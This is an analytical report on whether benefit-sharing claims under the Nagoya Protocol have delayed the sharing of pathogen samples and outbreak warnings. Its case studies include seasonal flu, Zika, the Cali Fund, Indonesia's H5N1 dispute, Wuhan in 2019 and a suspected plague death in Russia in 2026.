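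### The delays on record

The best-documented delays concern seasonal flu. The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a laboratory network that WHO coordinates, needs thousands of virus samples a year from as many countries as possible, according to a WHO analysis reported by Intellectual Property Watch (2017). Experts use the samples to choose the strains for the next season's vaccine. Laboratories in the network then prepare candidate vaccine viruses, which manufacturers grow in bulk. A sample that arrives after the date for choosing strains cannot influence that season's vaccine.

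In late 2018, national flu centres in Southeast Asia and South America held back viruses because sharing them conflicted with new national laws on access. GISAID's *Report on the Public Health Implications of Nagoya Protocol* (2019) notes that these centres had a long record of sharing on time. GISAID runs a database through which laboratories exchange flu sequences, so it has an interest in keeping these exchanges free of permits. Katee and Tiambo add that the centres missed the vaccine composition meeting. Their account follows GISAID's almost word for word, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

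Katee and Tiambo also describe two delays in Europe. WHO's collaborating centres waited three months before they could ship manufacturers a candidate virus that fell under French access law. For three weeks, a manufacturer in Switzerland could not use a virus that WHO had recommended, because nobody was sure how to obtain consent, who counted as the "user", or whether the Swiss law applied to seasonal flu. Both viruses had already reached WHO's network. Paperwork between rich countries' laboratories and vaccine companies caused the delays, and no poor country was demanding benefits in return.

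WHO took such incidents seriously. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Board Sceptical On Changes To Global Flu Framework* reports that a WHO analysis described two recent problems with sharing seasonal flu viruses, which affected both the network and vaccine manufacturers. The analysis did not name the countries involved.

These cases provide no evidence about late warnings, because ordinary seasonal flu would rarely meet the test in Annex 2 and no warning was due. The delays therefore affect only the delivery of material, and may not have slowed the sharing of sequences. In January 2017, Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported WHO as saying that countries were sharing less physical virus. An independent mechanism for sharing virus sequences, which WHO's flu network uses, reported that sequence sharing was rising. Laboratories may have been sending sequences instead of samples because sequencing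 had become easier, which would reduce shipments even without the Protocol.

Brazil's handling of Zika is the main example outside influenza. Brazil had not joined the Protocol, but it had regulated access to genetic resources since 2001. In November 2015, a new biodiversity law took effect before the government had issued the rules for applying it. In early 2016, as Zika spread through the Americas, foreign laboratories complained that Brazil was sending too few samples. The test developers Van Vooren interviewed also had trouble getting samples from Brazil.

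Brazil sent its warnings before the new law took effect, so the law cannot have delayed them. Brazil told WHO in March 2015 about an unexplained illness with a rash in the north-east of the country, confirmed Zika in May, and in October reported an unusual number of babies born with small heads. The older permit rules were in force at the time, and they did not stop Brazil from reporting the outbreak. Zika had probably spread for months before anyone recognised it, but that was a failure of detection.

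| Case | What arrived late | Known delay | Was a notification late as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu centres in Southeast Asia and South America, 2018 | Seasonal flu samples | Long enough to miss the vaccine meeting | None was due |
| France | Candidate vaccine virus | 3 months | None was due |
| Switzerland | Permission to use a candidate vaccine virus | 3 weeks | None was due |
| Brazil, Zika, 2016 | Patient samples | No count of days | No sign that the permit law delayed it |

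Zika is the only one of these cases that tests the link between benefit claims and warnings, and there the warning went ahead without the samples. One outbreak is weak evidence for a general rule, particularly because the dispute over samples flared up after the warnings. The case therefore cannot show how a government already fighting over samples would behave when a new disease appeared.

### What critics and defenders make of the delays

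The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA) represents companies that need the viruses and would have to pay for them. Its statement to WHO's Executive Board, *Public Health implications of the implementation of the Nagoya Protocol*, supported the aims of both treaties and asked that national laws not delay the response to outbreaks. IFPMA also commissioned the law firm Covington & Burling, where Van Vooren practises, to study the problem. The companies' interest is a reason for caution about his examples of Zika and mpox samples that laboratories could not obtain. The examples show that such obstacles occur, but because they come from interviews with people who ran into trouble, they cannot show how often others got samples without difficulty.

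Vaccine makers made a similar complaint to the trade publication Pink Sheet. They said that they increasingly had to negotiate a separate agreement with each country where a seasonal strain emerged, and that this could delay vaccines for both hemispheres.

IFPMA's director-general took the argument further during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Katee and Tiambo, who work at a livestock research institute in Nairobi, he argued that if China had followed the Protocol, it could have had to discuss with other countries, one at a time, how to share the genome of the new coronavirus. Katee and Tiambo even write that WHO's policy of rapid sharing breaches the Protocol. This overstates what the treaty does. It gives the providing country a right to demand consent and terms, but a country that wants to publish a genome at once can choose not to use that right. The Protocol makes delay lawful for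 a government that wants to bargain, and likely where a badly written statute leaves officials unsure.

The microbiologists' complaint is harder to dismiss because most of their work has no commercial value to share. Knauf and colleagues at the German Primate Center accept that countries have sovereign rights over their biological resources, but ask for simplified rules for non-commercial research and a fast track for pathogens. Researchers who study animal viruses before an outbreak cannot easily invoke an emergency, and their grants often cannot cover months of negotiation.

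Third World Network, an advocacy and research organisation based in Malaysia, replies that the documented delays are few and that poorer countries have often provided samples without getting a fair return. The record does contain only a handful of incidents, compared with thousands of flu samples a year. But nobody has counted delays systematically, and the record misses cases where a laboratory gave up on a permit or never applied for one.

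The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists that supports the Nagoya Protocol, objects in *The public health implications of implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* (2021) that critics have presented delays involving seasonal flu as though they involved pandemic flu. It says there have been no delays with pandemic flu and credits the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, a separate WHO arrangement from 2011 that covers flu viruses with pandemic potential and pairs sharing them with access to vaccines.

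The activists are right about the distinction, but an absence of delays in pandemic flu proves little because the last flu pandemic was in 2009, before the Protocol existed. In a possible counterexample, Katee and Tiambo report that in 2018 China withheld samples of H7N9, a virus with pandemic potential, despite repeated requests from the United States and Britain. China gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether a claim to benefits was a factor. It had notified WHO of H7N9 five years earlier, so the virus was already known.

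WHO's 2016 study of the Protocol took a position between the two sides. According to PAHO (2023), its central conclusion was that the Protocol has implications for the response to infectious disease, including opportunities to advance both public health and fair sharing. GISAID objected that WHO had described the opportunities and left out the risks. The Protocol's effects depend largely on how each country writes its statute, and the two sides disagree less about this than they appear to. ASIL describes the existing statutes as an inconsistent patchwork that creates uncertainty and red tape, which helps neither laboratories that need samples quickly nor governments that want royalties.

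### Paying for sequence data without restricting it

Permits work badly for sequence data because nobody has to ask for a genome once it is in a public database. In November 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). The decision instead leaves the data open and asks companies that profit from such data to pay into a common fund, the Cali Fund. A company does not have to trace which genome led to which product, or negotiate with the country where the organism came from.

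The decision applies to sectors such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, and biotechnology. A company should contribute if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: US$20 million in assets, US$50 million in sales and US$5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. A biotechnology firm with assets of US$25 million, sales of US$40 million and profits of US$6 million exceeds the asset and profit thresholds, so it should pay US$60,000 based on profit or US$40,000 based on revenue. Mongabay's *New Cali Fund plans to make companies pay for benefiting from nature* (2024) reports an estimate that Moderna would have paid US$30 million on about US$30 billion of COVID-19 vaccine sales.

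In return, the company gets a certificate that it has shared monetary benefits under the scheme for that year. Public databases and public research institutes owe no money. Databases should tell their users about the fund, ask for the country of origin and stay consistent with open access.

Access therefore does not depend on payment. A researcher can download a virus genome within minutes of its publication, and so can a company that has never paid. This keeps research fast, but it also means nobody can withhold the data from a company that refuses to contribute. The decision provides no other way to press companies to pay. It says companies "should" pay, and only invites governments to pass measures that encourage them to do so.

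Hardly any companies have paid. The fund opened in February 2025, and UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows a single contribution by the end of that year, US$1,000 from a British company, TierraViva AI. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that by 20 October 2026 the total had reached US$7,085, from three companies, with another US$3,571 pledged. The fund's designers had said it could raise a billion dollars a year.

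Companies have several reasons not to contribute to the fund. Juliette Landry of the Paris think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. An adviser at the organisation Plant-for-the-Planet knew of no country that had passed, or was even discussing, a law to encourage contributions. Companies also fear paying twice, because the Cali decision leaves national benefit-sharing laws in place and a government that charges for sequence data might not accept the fund's certificate. IFPMA says that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines.

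The Convention's parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, where they had planned to settle the thresholds and rates. The conference president's draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, instead reaffirmed the rates as indicative and proposed a working group to report to the next conference. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) says that conference will take place in 2028. The draft would let the fund pay out before then only if it reached US$150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Carbon Brief reports that governments approved all the major texts in Yerevan.

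Even if it were full, the fund would give a country with an outbreak little that it wants. The money is meant mainly for conservation and building scientific capacity, and it does not buy vaccines. At least half is to go, where appropriate, to indigenous peoples and local communities. Physical samples remain under the permit laws, and the fund does not cover sequence data for which another treaty arranges benefit-sharing, unless that treaty opts in. Governments are negotiating separate terms for pathogens at WHO.

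The fund's failure so far is weak evidence against separating payment from access, because paying is also voluntary. A government could leave all genomes open and still tax the companies that use them, as it taxes fuel to pay for roads that anyone may drive on. Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure and expects its future to depend on whether governments create the right conditions for companies to pay.

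## Indonesia and H5N1 influenza, 2006 to 2008

Indonesia's government was the first to use the Convention on Biological Diversity to claim control of a virus, as Rourke recounts in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data* (2020). At the end of 2006, it stopped routinely sending WHO's laboratories samples of H5N1, a bird flu that killed most of the people known to have caught it. The government wanted a share of the vaccines that companies made from the samples. In June 2008, with that dispute unresolved, the health minister said that the government would no longer promptly announce deaths from the disease. This was a separate decision, and Indonesia had gone on announcing cases for well over a year after it stopped sending samples.

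### How an Indonesian virus reached a vaccine company

WHO's influenza network had shared samples by custom since 1952. National laboratories sent them free of charge to a few reference laboratories, which passed useful strains to vaccine companies. WHO had never drawn up a legal agreement for these transfers, but in March 2005 it issued guidance that the reference laboratories would not pass samples outside the network without the supplying country's permission, and would seek permission before publishing results.

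Indonesia found its first human cases in July 2005 and sent all its clinical specimens to CDC and Hong Kong University. CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), from a news service at the University of Minnesota, summarises the government's account of what went wrong. In April 2006 foreign scientists began presenting analyses of Indonesian viruses at conferences without telling Indonesia. In May the virus infected eight blood relatives and killed seven, and critics attacked Indonesia for releasing genetic data only to a small circle of researchers. The government then had its sequences placed in a public database. It also decided to confirm cases in its own laboratories, though it kept sending samples to CDC for risk assessment and vaccine strains.

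Late in 2006 a journalist told Indonesian officials that an Australian company was planning a vaccine based on a virus they had given to the network. The officials said this broke the 2005 guidance. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, adds that WHO acknowledged patent applications on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses, which the applicants had filed without the supplying countries' consent.

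Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, had a grievance dating from 2005. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) cites her account of trying to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu for Indonesia's early patients that year, when rich countries without a single human case were stockpiling it. She expected the same to happen with a pandemic vaccine, even one made from an Indonesian virus.

### What Indonesia sent

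Most accounts date the halt to December 2006, but the government dates it to January 2007. Supari then promised several times to resume sharing. On 16 February 2007, she and WHO issued a joint statement in which Indonesia agreed to start sharing viruses again (CIDRAP, *Indonesia to resume sharing H5N1 samples with WHO*, 2007). She made the same promise in March, in return for new WHO rules on sharing samples. In May, CIDRAP reported that the government was still withholding samples because it wanted a written guarantee that drug companies would not get them without its consent.

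The known shipments were small. CIDRAP's *CDC expecting H5N1 samples from Indonesia* (2008) lists three samples in May 2007, which contained no viable virus, and one in August, meant to show that the virus behind cases on Bali had not mutated. In February 2008 Indonesia sent CDC 15 samples from two patients, which Supari said were for risk assessment only. Fidler also mentions September 2007 press reports of samples from two fatal cases on Bali. Together, these shipments covered at most seven patients. WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) counts 66 people in Indonesia who fell ill in 2007 and 2008.

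Indonesia had kept the rest of the material. A US Embassy Jakarta cable of 18 June 2008, *Indonesia*, reported that the Eijkman Institute, a research laboratory in Jakarta, was working through archived samples from 60 patients from 2007 and 2008. These were roughly all the patients from those years in whom the country had confirmed the disease by then.

The government was more willing to share sequence data than virus samples. In May 2008 it began uploading H5N1 sequences to GISAID's new database, according to CIDRAP's *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008). Richard Webby, a flu researcher in Memphis, welcomed this but called scientists' ability to predict a virus's properties from its sequence "embarrassingly poor". A sequence could not reliably show whether antibodies against one strain would work on another, which experts need to know to choose a vaccine strain. Adolfo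 Garcia-Sastre, a virologist in New York, was more optimistic because laboratories could use the sequences to make materials for testing this themselves.

Supari was open about using the samples as leverage. Elbe quotes her book on the dispute, where she says she was happy to learn that the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others because this meant "bargaining power!" In February 2007 she turned down WHO's offer of a better laboratory and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She regarded the offer as charity and wanted benefits as a right that came with supplying the virus. Some researchers were suspicious of her motives because Indonesia signed a memorandum with the American vaccine producer Baxter soon after restricting its samples.

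Indonesia got governments to negotiate by withholding its samples. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and asked WHO to set up an international vaccine stockpile and draft standard terms for sharing viruses. Talks in Singapore in July and in Geneva in November ended without agreement, and negotiations continued until 2011.

### The legal quarrel over samples

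Indonesia argued that it could decide who received the viruses because they came from its territory. Fidler finds this plausible. No treaty governed the flu network, and the health regulations in force when the dispute began did not cover influenza. It would also be hard to show that countries had been sharing samples out of a sense of legal obligation. The language of consent and shared benefits came from the biodiversity convention.

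But Fidler thinks the convention was a poor fit. Its drafters wanted to protect resources that a country had looked after and might profit from, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia. Rourke replies that viruses are "unequivocally" genetic resources under the convention, whether or not they ought to be. The convention's broad definition of genetic resources supports this reading.

WHO and the United States argued that withholding samples was incompatible with the IHR. Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, told the Assembly in May 2007 that countries which did not share the virus would fail the regulations. The American delegation said every nation had to share data and samples "on a timely basis and without preconditions". But the 2005 regulations did not come into force until 15 June 2007, about six months after the halt. Fidler describes a possible answer to this objection, that a state which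 has accepted a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it comes into force. Indonesia had accepted the regulations by letting the December 2006 deadline for rejecting them pass.

That answer works only if the regulations cover samples, and their notification articles mention only information. Fidler sets out the best case for including samples. Surveillance depends on them, so a good-faith reading of the duty to inform would include samples needed to assess a risk. Under that reading, states could still bargain over the use of those samples in vaccines. But an early draft listed "materials and samples" separately from information, and only for suspected deliberate releases. Governments left even that limited mention of samples out of the final text.

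Indonesia had the stronger argument, but its reading of the regulations also committed it to reporting cases. In *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), four Indonesian scientists and officials, including Supari, defended the halt and argued that the regulations could be read as requiring countries to share only public health information. A confirmed human case is plainly public health information. The paper appeared in June 2008, the same month Supari said the government would stop announcing cases promptly.

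### What Indonesia reported

WHO's count of Indonesian cases fell behind Indonesia's own soon after the halt in sample sharing. WHO required a foreign laboratory to confirm each case, and foreign laboratories had no samples to test. The gap was not due to the government hiding cases. In April 2007 Indonesia counted 94 cases and WHO counted 81, according to a US cable republished as Scoop's *Indonesia*.

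On 16 May WHO added 15 cases, some dating back to late January. CIDRAP's *WHO confirms backlog of 15 Indonesian H5N1 cases* (2007) explains that WHO had inspected the national laboratory and would now accept its results. Indonesian officials had already announced these cases. The dispute had therefore delayed WHO's confirmation by up to three and a half months, and WHO ended the delay by dropping a requirement that depended on samples.

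For the next year, WHO usually published news of a death within days. Its *Disease Outbreak News* (2007) carried one such notice on 15 June 2007, the day the new regulations came into force. The table compares that notice with some later ones.

| Date of death | WHO notice | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2007 | WHO, 15 June 2007 | 3 |
| 2 February 2008 | WHO, 5 February 2008 | 3 |
| 10 and 15 February 2008 | WHO, 21 February 2008 | 11 and 6 |
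| 23 April 2008 | WHO, 30 April 2008 | 7 |
| 14 May and 3 June 2008 | WHO, 19 June 2008 | 36 and 16 |
| 29 November 2008 | WHO, 9 December 2008 | 10 |
| 16 December 2008 and 2 January 2009 | WHO, 22 January 2009 | 37 and 20 |
| 25 January 2010 | WHO, 12 February 2010 | 18 |
| 27 August and 17 September 2010 | WHO, 18 October 2010 | 52 and 31 |

These figures measure how long the public waited. The ministry could have notified WHO earlier in confidence, and WHO staff told the American embassy that they did not officially report a case until the minister's office had announced it.

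The policy changed on 5 June 2008, when Supari confirmed that a 15-year-old girl had tested positive on 13 May and died the next day. CIDRAP's *Indonesia quits offering prompt notice of H5N1 cases* (2008) gives two versions of the new policy. The Associated Press understood that the ministry would confirm cases only after the media had reported them, while Reuters understood that it would publish the death toll every six months. Supari said she wanted attention on the government's achievements against bird flu. The ministry had already become less open, according to CTV News' *Indonesia to no longer announce bird flu deaths*. It used to announce deaths by e-mail, but for several months it had often posted them where they were hard to find on its website.

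It is less clear whether Supari also meant to stop notifying WHO. US Embassy Jakarta's *Indonesia* (2008), a cable of 6 June, reports that she had told her staff to stop reporting deaths to WHO. Many of them disagreed, and one was writing to tell her that the policy broke national law. WHO had asked about several recent cases and received no answer. But a week later, in CIDRAP's *Indonesian government mum as AP reports H5N1 case* (2008), David Heymann, a WHO assistant director-general, said that WHO's Jakarta office had received official notice that the minister would continue reporting confirmed infections under the IHR.

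On 19 June WHO said Indonesia had officially notified it of the girl's death and one other. CIDRAP's *Indonesia confirms 2 recent avian flu deaths* (2008) quotes a WHO official as saying earlier that week that the agency knew of recent cases unofficially but was still waiting for official notice. Indonesia therefore took about a month to notify WHO of a laboratory-confirmed case that the regulations required it to report within 24 hours. Journalists and informal contacts partly made up for the delay.

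By the end of the year the ministry had decided to notify WHO in confidence. US Embassy Jakarta's *Indonesia* (2008), a cable of 5 December, reports that in late November the ministry notified WHO of an infected nine-year-old from Riau province and asked it to keep the case confidential until the ministry announced it. WHO's local office did not consider this a breach of the regulations, because they allow WHO to keep notifications confidential unless other countries are at risk.

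The case of a 15-year-old girl from Semarang, who died in early November, was more serious. Staff at the national research institute told the embassy that she had tested positive, but Supari publicly denied it and the ministry refused to discuss the case with WHO. If the staff were right, Indonesia concealed a case that it had a duty to report. The ministry had also barred WHO staff from investigating suspected cases, though as recently as June a WHO spokesman had said that the quarrel over viruses had not damaged joint investigations.

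Public reporting almost stopped in 2009. On 28 December the ministry disclosed 20 cases from that year, 19 of them fatal, in a single short notice. CIDRAP's *Indonesia reports 20 H5N1 cases -- 19 fatal -- since January* (2009) notes that the ministry had identified the latest case on 23 September, 96 days before the notice. An official had told the press about four deaths in March, but WHO did not add them to its count at the time.

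### Whether the quarrel spread to the warnings

The minister who held back the samples also restricted the news, and she distrusted WHO, which was asking for both. In February 2008 the press reported on her book, which accused WHO of conspiring to profit from H5N1 vaccines and the United States of planning to turn the virus into a weapon. When she defended the new policy on announcing deaths, she complained that people sometimes "only give hurtful comments instead of helping". This remark is the best direct evidence that resentment over benefits affected the reporting of cases, but it is vague.

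The timing suggests that Supari did not restrict case announcements as a bargaining tactic. Indonesia withheld samples throughout 2007 but still announced its cases, which helped its bargaining position because each new case was evidence that other governments needed the virus. Three weeks before Supari restricted the announcements, Indonesia had begun sharing its sequences more freely. She did not offer to resume prompt reports in exchange for vaccines. Indonesia also had a recent reason to worry about its image, because in March the UN Food and Agriculture Organization had said publicly that the country was failing to control the disease in poultry.

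Events after Supari left office in 2009 also suggest that Indonesia's policies on sharing samples and reporting cases could change independently. Her successor, Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, told reporters that sharing samples would depend on the outcome of the treaty talks, according to Taipei Times (2009). Yet within months the ministry had disclosed the 2009 cases and resumed announcing individual ones, as *WHO Updates Indonesia's Bird Flu Cases* (2010) shows. The announcements were still slow, even though the minister who had made slow reporting a policy was gone, and two deaths in the second half of 2010 took 31 and 52 days to be announced.

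WHO's notices, the embassy's cables and the press together give strong evidence that in mid-2008 Indonesia's reports became late, but the evidence that the dispute over samples caused this is weak. Domestic politics could explain both the late reports and the withholding of samples. Elbe cites interviews from 2008 in which some Indonesian officials said that Supari was using the virus dispute to distract from other political failures. The record also concerns a virus that WHO had been following for years. The WHO official who spoke to CIDRAP in June 2008 said that the recent deaths had not changed the agency's view of the risk, and that an unusual cluster would have brought much stronger pressure to share information.

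Separating the duty to notify from the vaccine talks did have some effect. Officials inside the ministry could object that the new policy was illegal, and WHO could ask for an assurance without first settling the dispute over samples, which it received within about a week. But Heymann then told the Associated Press that a delay of several weeks did not matter as long as the virus was "known about and handled properly", so WHO was not insisting on the 24-hour limit.

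### The 2011 Framework and the MERS dispute

The negotiations over flu viruses ended in May 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which puts virus sharing and benefits on an equal footing. Countries share flu viruses with pandemic potential through WHO's network, and companies that want them sign a standard contract with WHO. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* reports that a vaccine manufacturer would typically promise WHO at least 10 percent of its vaccine production during a pandemic, as a donation or at an affordable price. The Framework leaves notification to the IHR, so a country must report an outbreak whether or not any company has signed a contract. The Framework is not legally binding, and ASIL notes that it only encourages countries to share sequence data promptly. Rourke objects that by recognising states' sovereign rights over these viruses, WHO turned Indonesia's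 claim into a legal norm for all pathogens and gave countries a reason to withhold samples when they are most valuable. The Framework probably strengthened that norm more than it created it, since Rourke also describes governments controlling access to SARS and flu viruses from 2003, and the biodiversity convention already supported Indonesia's claim.

In 2012 a microbiologist in Jeddah sent a patient's specimen to Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, apparently without the Saudi health ministry's consent. Scientists there identified the MERS coronavirus and applied for a patent on its genetic sequence. Saudi Arabia protested that the patent violated its sovereign authority. Critics complained that the world had learned of the virus from ProMED-mail, an e-mail service for outbreak reports, before hearing from the Saudi government.

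## Late or incomplete warnings where no benefit was claimed

On 30 December 2019, ProMED-mail, the e-mail service that had spread the first news of MERS, carried an early report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. WHO learned of that outbreak from public sources, and in October 2026 it learned the same way that a worker at a Russian plague laboratory had died. Neither China nor Russia is known to have asked for vaccines or royalties in return for a pathogen. Both already had an unconditional duty to report, and both answered WHO's questions late. The two cases give some idea of how much delay would remain if governments never bargained over samples.

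### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

*COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) describes what officials did during these weeks. It is the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request. Much of what is known about the laboratories comes from the Chinese magazine Caixin and from the Associated Press (AP), which obtained internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings in 2020.

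| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 December | Doctors at a Wuhan hospital send fluid from a patient's lungs to a private sequencing company |
| 27 December | The company finds a coronavirus resembling SARS. At another hospital, Zhang Jixian reports an elderly couple and their son with an unusual pneumonia |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends urgent notices to hospitals, which leak online within hours |
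| 31 December | The commission publishes a statement about 27 patients. WHO staff find it, and the ProMED report |
| 1 January | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has a complete genome |
| 3 January | China tells WHO about 44 patients |
| 5 January | WHO publishes its first outbreak notice |
| 9 January | China announces that the cause is a new coronavirus |
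| 11 January | A scientist in Australia posts the genome on an open website |

China's message of 3 January came closest to a notification in this sequence, but it was a reply to WHO's question. WHO's China office had found the 31 December statement on a city website. In its first notice, WHO wrote that the office "was informed" of the cases that day, which obscured how it had learned of them. WHO explained what had happened only in a later chronology.

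WHO had official information seven days after Zhang Jixian's report on 27 December, and a genome was public after 15 days. The third interval, the time until China sent the virus to a foreign laboratory, has no clear end because there is no public record of it doing so in those weeks. Scientists in Melbourne grew the virus from a sample taken from a traveller who had flown in from Wuhan, and announced this on 29 January, 33 days after Zhang's report.

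China's delay in 2019 was shorter than its delay with H7N9 in 2013, when 33 days passed between a doctor's report and the notification. But nearly all of those 33 days were spent identifying the virus, whereas in 2019 a company had found a SARS-like coronavirus on the day the count begins. The genome was published 15 days later, on 11 January, and a state laboratory had had it by 2 January, at least nine days earlier.

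### How domestic controls held back the genome

On 1 January, according to Caixin, an official of the provincial health commission telephoned a sequencing company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy the ones it had. Two days later the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, issued a confidential notice to laboratories across the country. It ordered them to hand their samples to designated institutes or destroy them, and it barred anyone from publishing anything about the virus without permission. China first gave WHO official information on the same day.

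Liu Dengfeng, an official of the commission, later confirmed that the government had told some laboratories to destroy samples. Liu said they were not equipped to store a dangerous virus safely. That is a sound reason to move samples, but it doesn't explain a ban on publishing the genome sequence, which can be stored safely as a text file.

Two more state laboratories had sequenced the virus by 5 January, but none of the three had published the sequence. AP blamed competition within the Chinese public health system and tight control of information. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai whose team had also sequenced the virus by 5 January, warned the authorities that it resembled SARS. On 11 January Zhang let a collaborator, Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney, post the sequence. By the next day, the government's laboratories had released theirs. The Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's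 laboratory that day for "rectification".

At least one state scientist had tried to publish much earlier. Documents that a US congressional committee released in 2024 show that on 28 December Ren Lili, of the Institute of Pathogen Biology in Beijing, submitted a nearly complete genome to GenBank, a public database run by the US government. GenBank staff asked for missing technical details, received no answer and removed the submission from their queue in mid-January. If GenBank had published it, the second interval might have been a few days long. It is unclear whether Ren failed to answer because of the new controls or for a more ordinary reason.

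Rivalry over credit is close to a claim for benefits, but here the rivalry was among Chinese institutes. Nothing in the published record suggests that a foreign government could have got the genome sooner by offering China better terms.

Even a prompt first message would not have given WHO what it needed. Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 patients from 11 to 16 January, and China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. In AP's recordings, WHO staff privately complained that China was giving them too little data, while WHO publicly praised the country in the hope of getting more. A government can therefore formally meet its duty to warn and still leave out the fact that matters most to everyone else.

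### A death at a plague institute

On 29 September 2026 a hospital in Shelekhov, a town outside the Siberian city of Irkutsk, admitted a 28-year-old woman with severe pneumonia. She worked at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute, and she died on the night of 1 to 2 October. Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026) reports that within hours the authorities quarantined the hospital because of what the regional governor called "a particularly dangerous infection", and Anna Popova, Russia's chief public health officer, flew in for an emergency meeting. Media outlets reported that the woman had caught pneumonic plague at work, but pro-government outlets soon deleted their reports.

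WHO read about the death on 2 October and wrote to Russia the next day, according to the Russia specialist Judy Twigg in *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (Think Global Health, 2026). Russia replied on 6 October without naming a cause. It said that the region had registered no recent case of plague and that about 200 contacts of the dead woman had gone into quarantine.

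*WHO Asks Russia For More Information About Death Of Plague Unit Employee* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that WHO officials publicly expressed dissatisfaction at a briefing on 7 October. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, said that WHO could not carry out a full risk assessment. It still wanted to know which tests Russian laboratories had run on the patient, how her contacts were, and whether a second employee also had pneumonia. Maria Van Kerkhove, who directs WHO's work on epidemics, asked what had killed the woman if plague had not.

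Russia's account of the same day was far more reassuring. Xinhua's *No epidemic risks from pneumonia case in Russia's Irkutsk* (2026) reports that Rospotrebnadzor, the federal agency for public health and consumer protection, said nearly 5,000 laboratory tests had found no dangerous pathogens and two commissions had found no accident at the institute. In *Роспотребнадзор направил в ВОЗ информацию о ситуации в Иркутской области*, an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Капустина (2026) wrote that WHO had published a position that there was no epidemic risk, although Tedros had just told reporters that WHO lacked the information to judge.

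The Russian statements also contradicted one another. On Tuesday 6 October the authorities said that all monitoring of contacts had ended, according to Young's *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (2026). On Wednesday Rospotrebnadzor said it was more than 90 percent complete. On Thursday, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete* (2026), officials announced that it was finished. The discrepancy is small and may reflect only poor coordination, but it makes the rest of the official account harder to judge.

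On 8 October the governor gave the all-clear and attributed the death to community-acquired pneumonia, according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026). That term means only that the patient developed pneumonia outside a hospital, and it doesn't identify the germ that caused it.

WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), the outbreak notice of 10 October, adds a little to Russia's first answer. By then Russia had told WHO that laboratories had tested the woman herself as well as her contacts for a range of microorganisms, and that the tests for high-threat pathogens were negative. No contact had developed symptoms, and there was no linked case of severe pneumonia. WHO found no evidence of spread but called the missing diagnosis "a key uncertainty". It had listed no further notice on the case by 17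 November. WHO's summary does not mention any sample going to a laboratory outside Russia, the step that could have settled the diagnosis.

Russia may not know what killed her. Doctors often fail to find the germ behind a pneumonia, and antibiotics given before sampling can hide a bacterium. But Russia could share a full list of the tests, with dates and methods, without sending any samples abroad, and this would let outside experts judge how firmly it had ruled out plague.

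Russia's information reached WHO after four days, if the count starts on 2 October, when officials first visibly treated the event as unusual. The other two intervals cannot be measured, because nobody has named a pathogen to sequence or ship.

### When one unexplained death must be reported

Officials must work through Annex 2's four questions for a suspected case of pneumonic plague, but they do not automatically have to notify. The cluster rule that governments added in 2024 does not apply to a single patient. The summary line of *Did Russia play by the rules in reporting lab worker's death?* (Emanuel, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, extends the notification duty to any death that could be a sign of an outbreak, but the treaty requires a yes to two of the four questions.

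On 2 October Russia could reasonably have found both. The death was unusual because a young laboratory worker had died quickly of something that doctors could not identify. Its impact was at least potentially serious, and officials treated it that way by quarantining a hospital and tracing 200 people. Spread to other countries was harder to argue for, because no contact had fallen ill. But enquiries from foreign officials and journalists count towards the fourth question, on trade and travel restrictions, and Russia received many such enquiries within days.

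Russia could reasonably argue that once tests for plague had come back negative and the contacts had stayed healthy, the event looked like one death from pneumonia, which countries do not report to WHO. It could also argue that the treaty's time limits for assessing and notifying would together have run to about 5 October, and WHO's letter arrived on 3 October.

Russia probably should have notified while plague was still suspected, since Annex 2 is designed to get a warning out before the diagnosis is certain. Whether Russia broke Article 6 is arguable, because that depends largely on when it finished its assessment and what it concluded, which only Russia knows.

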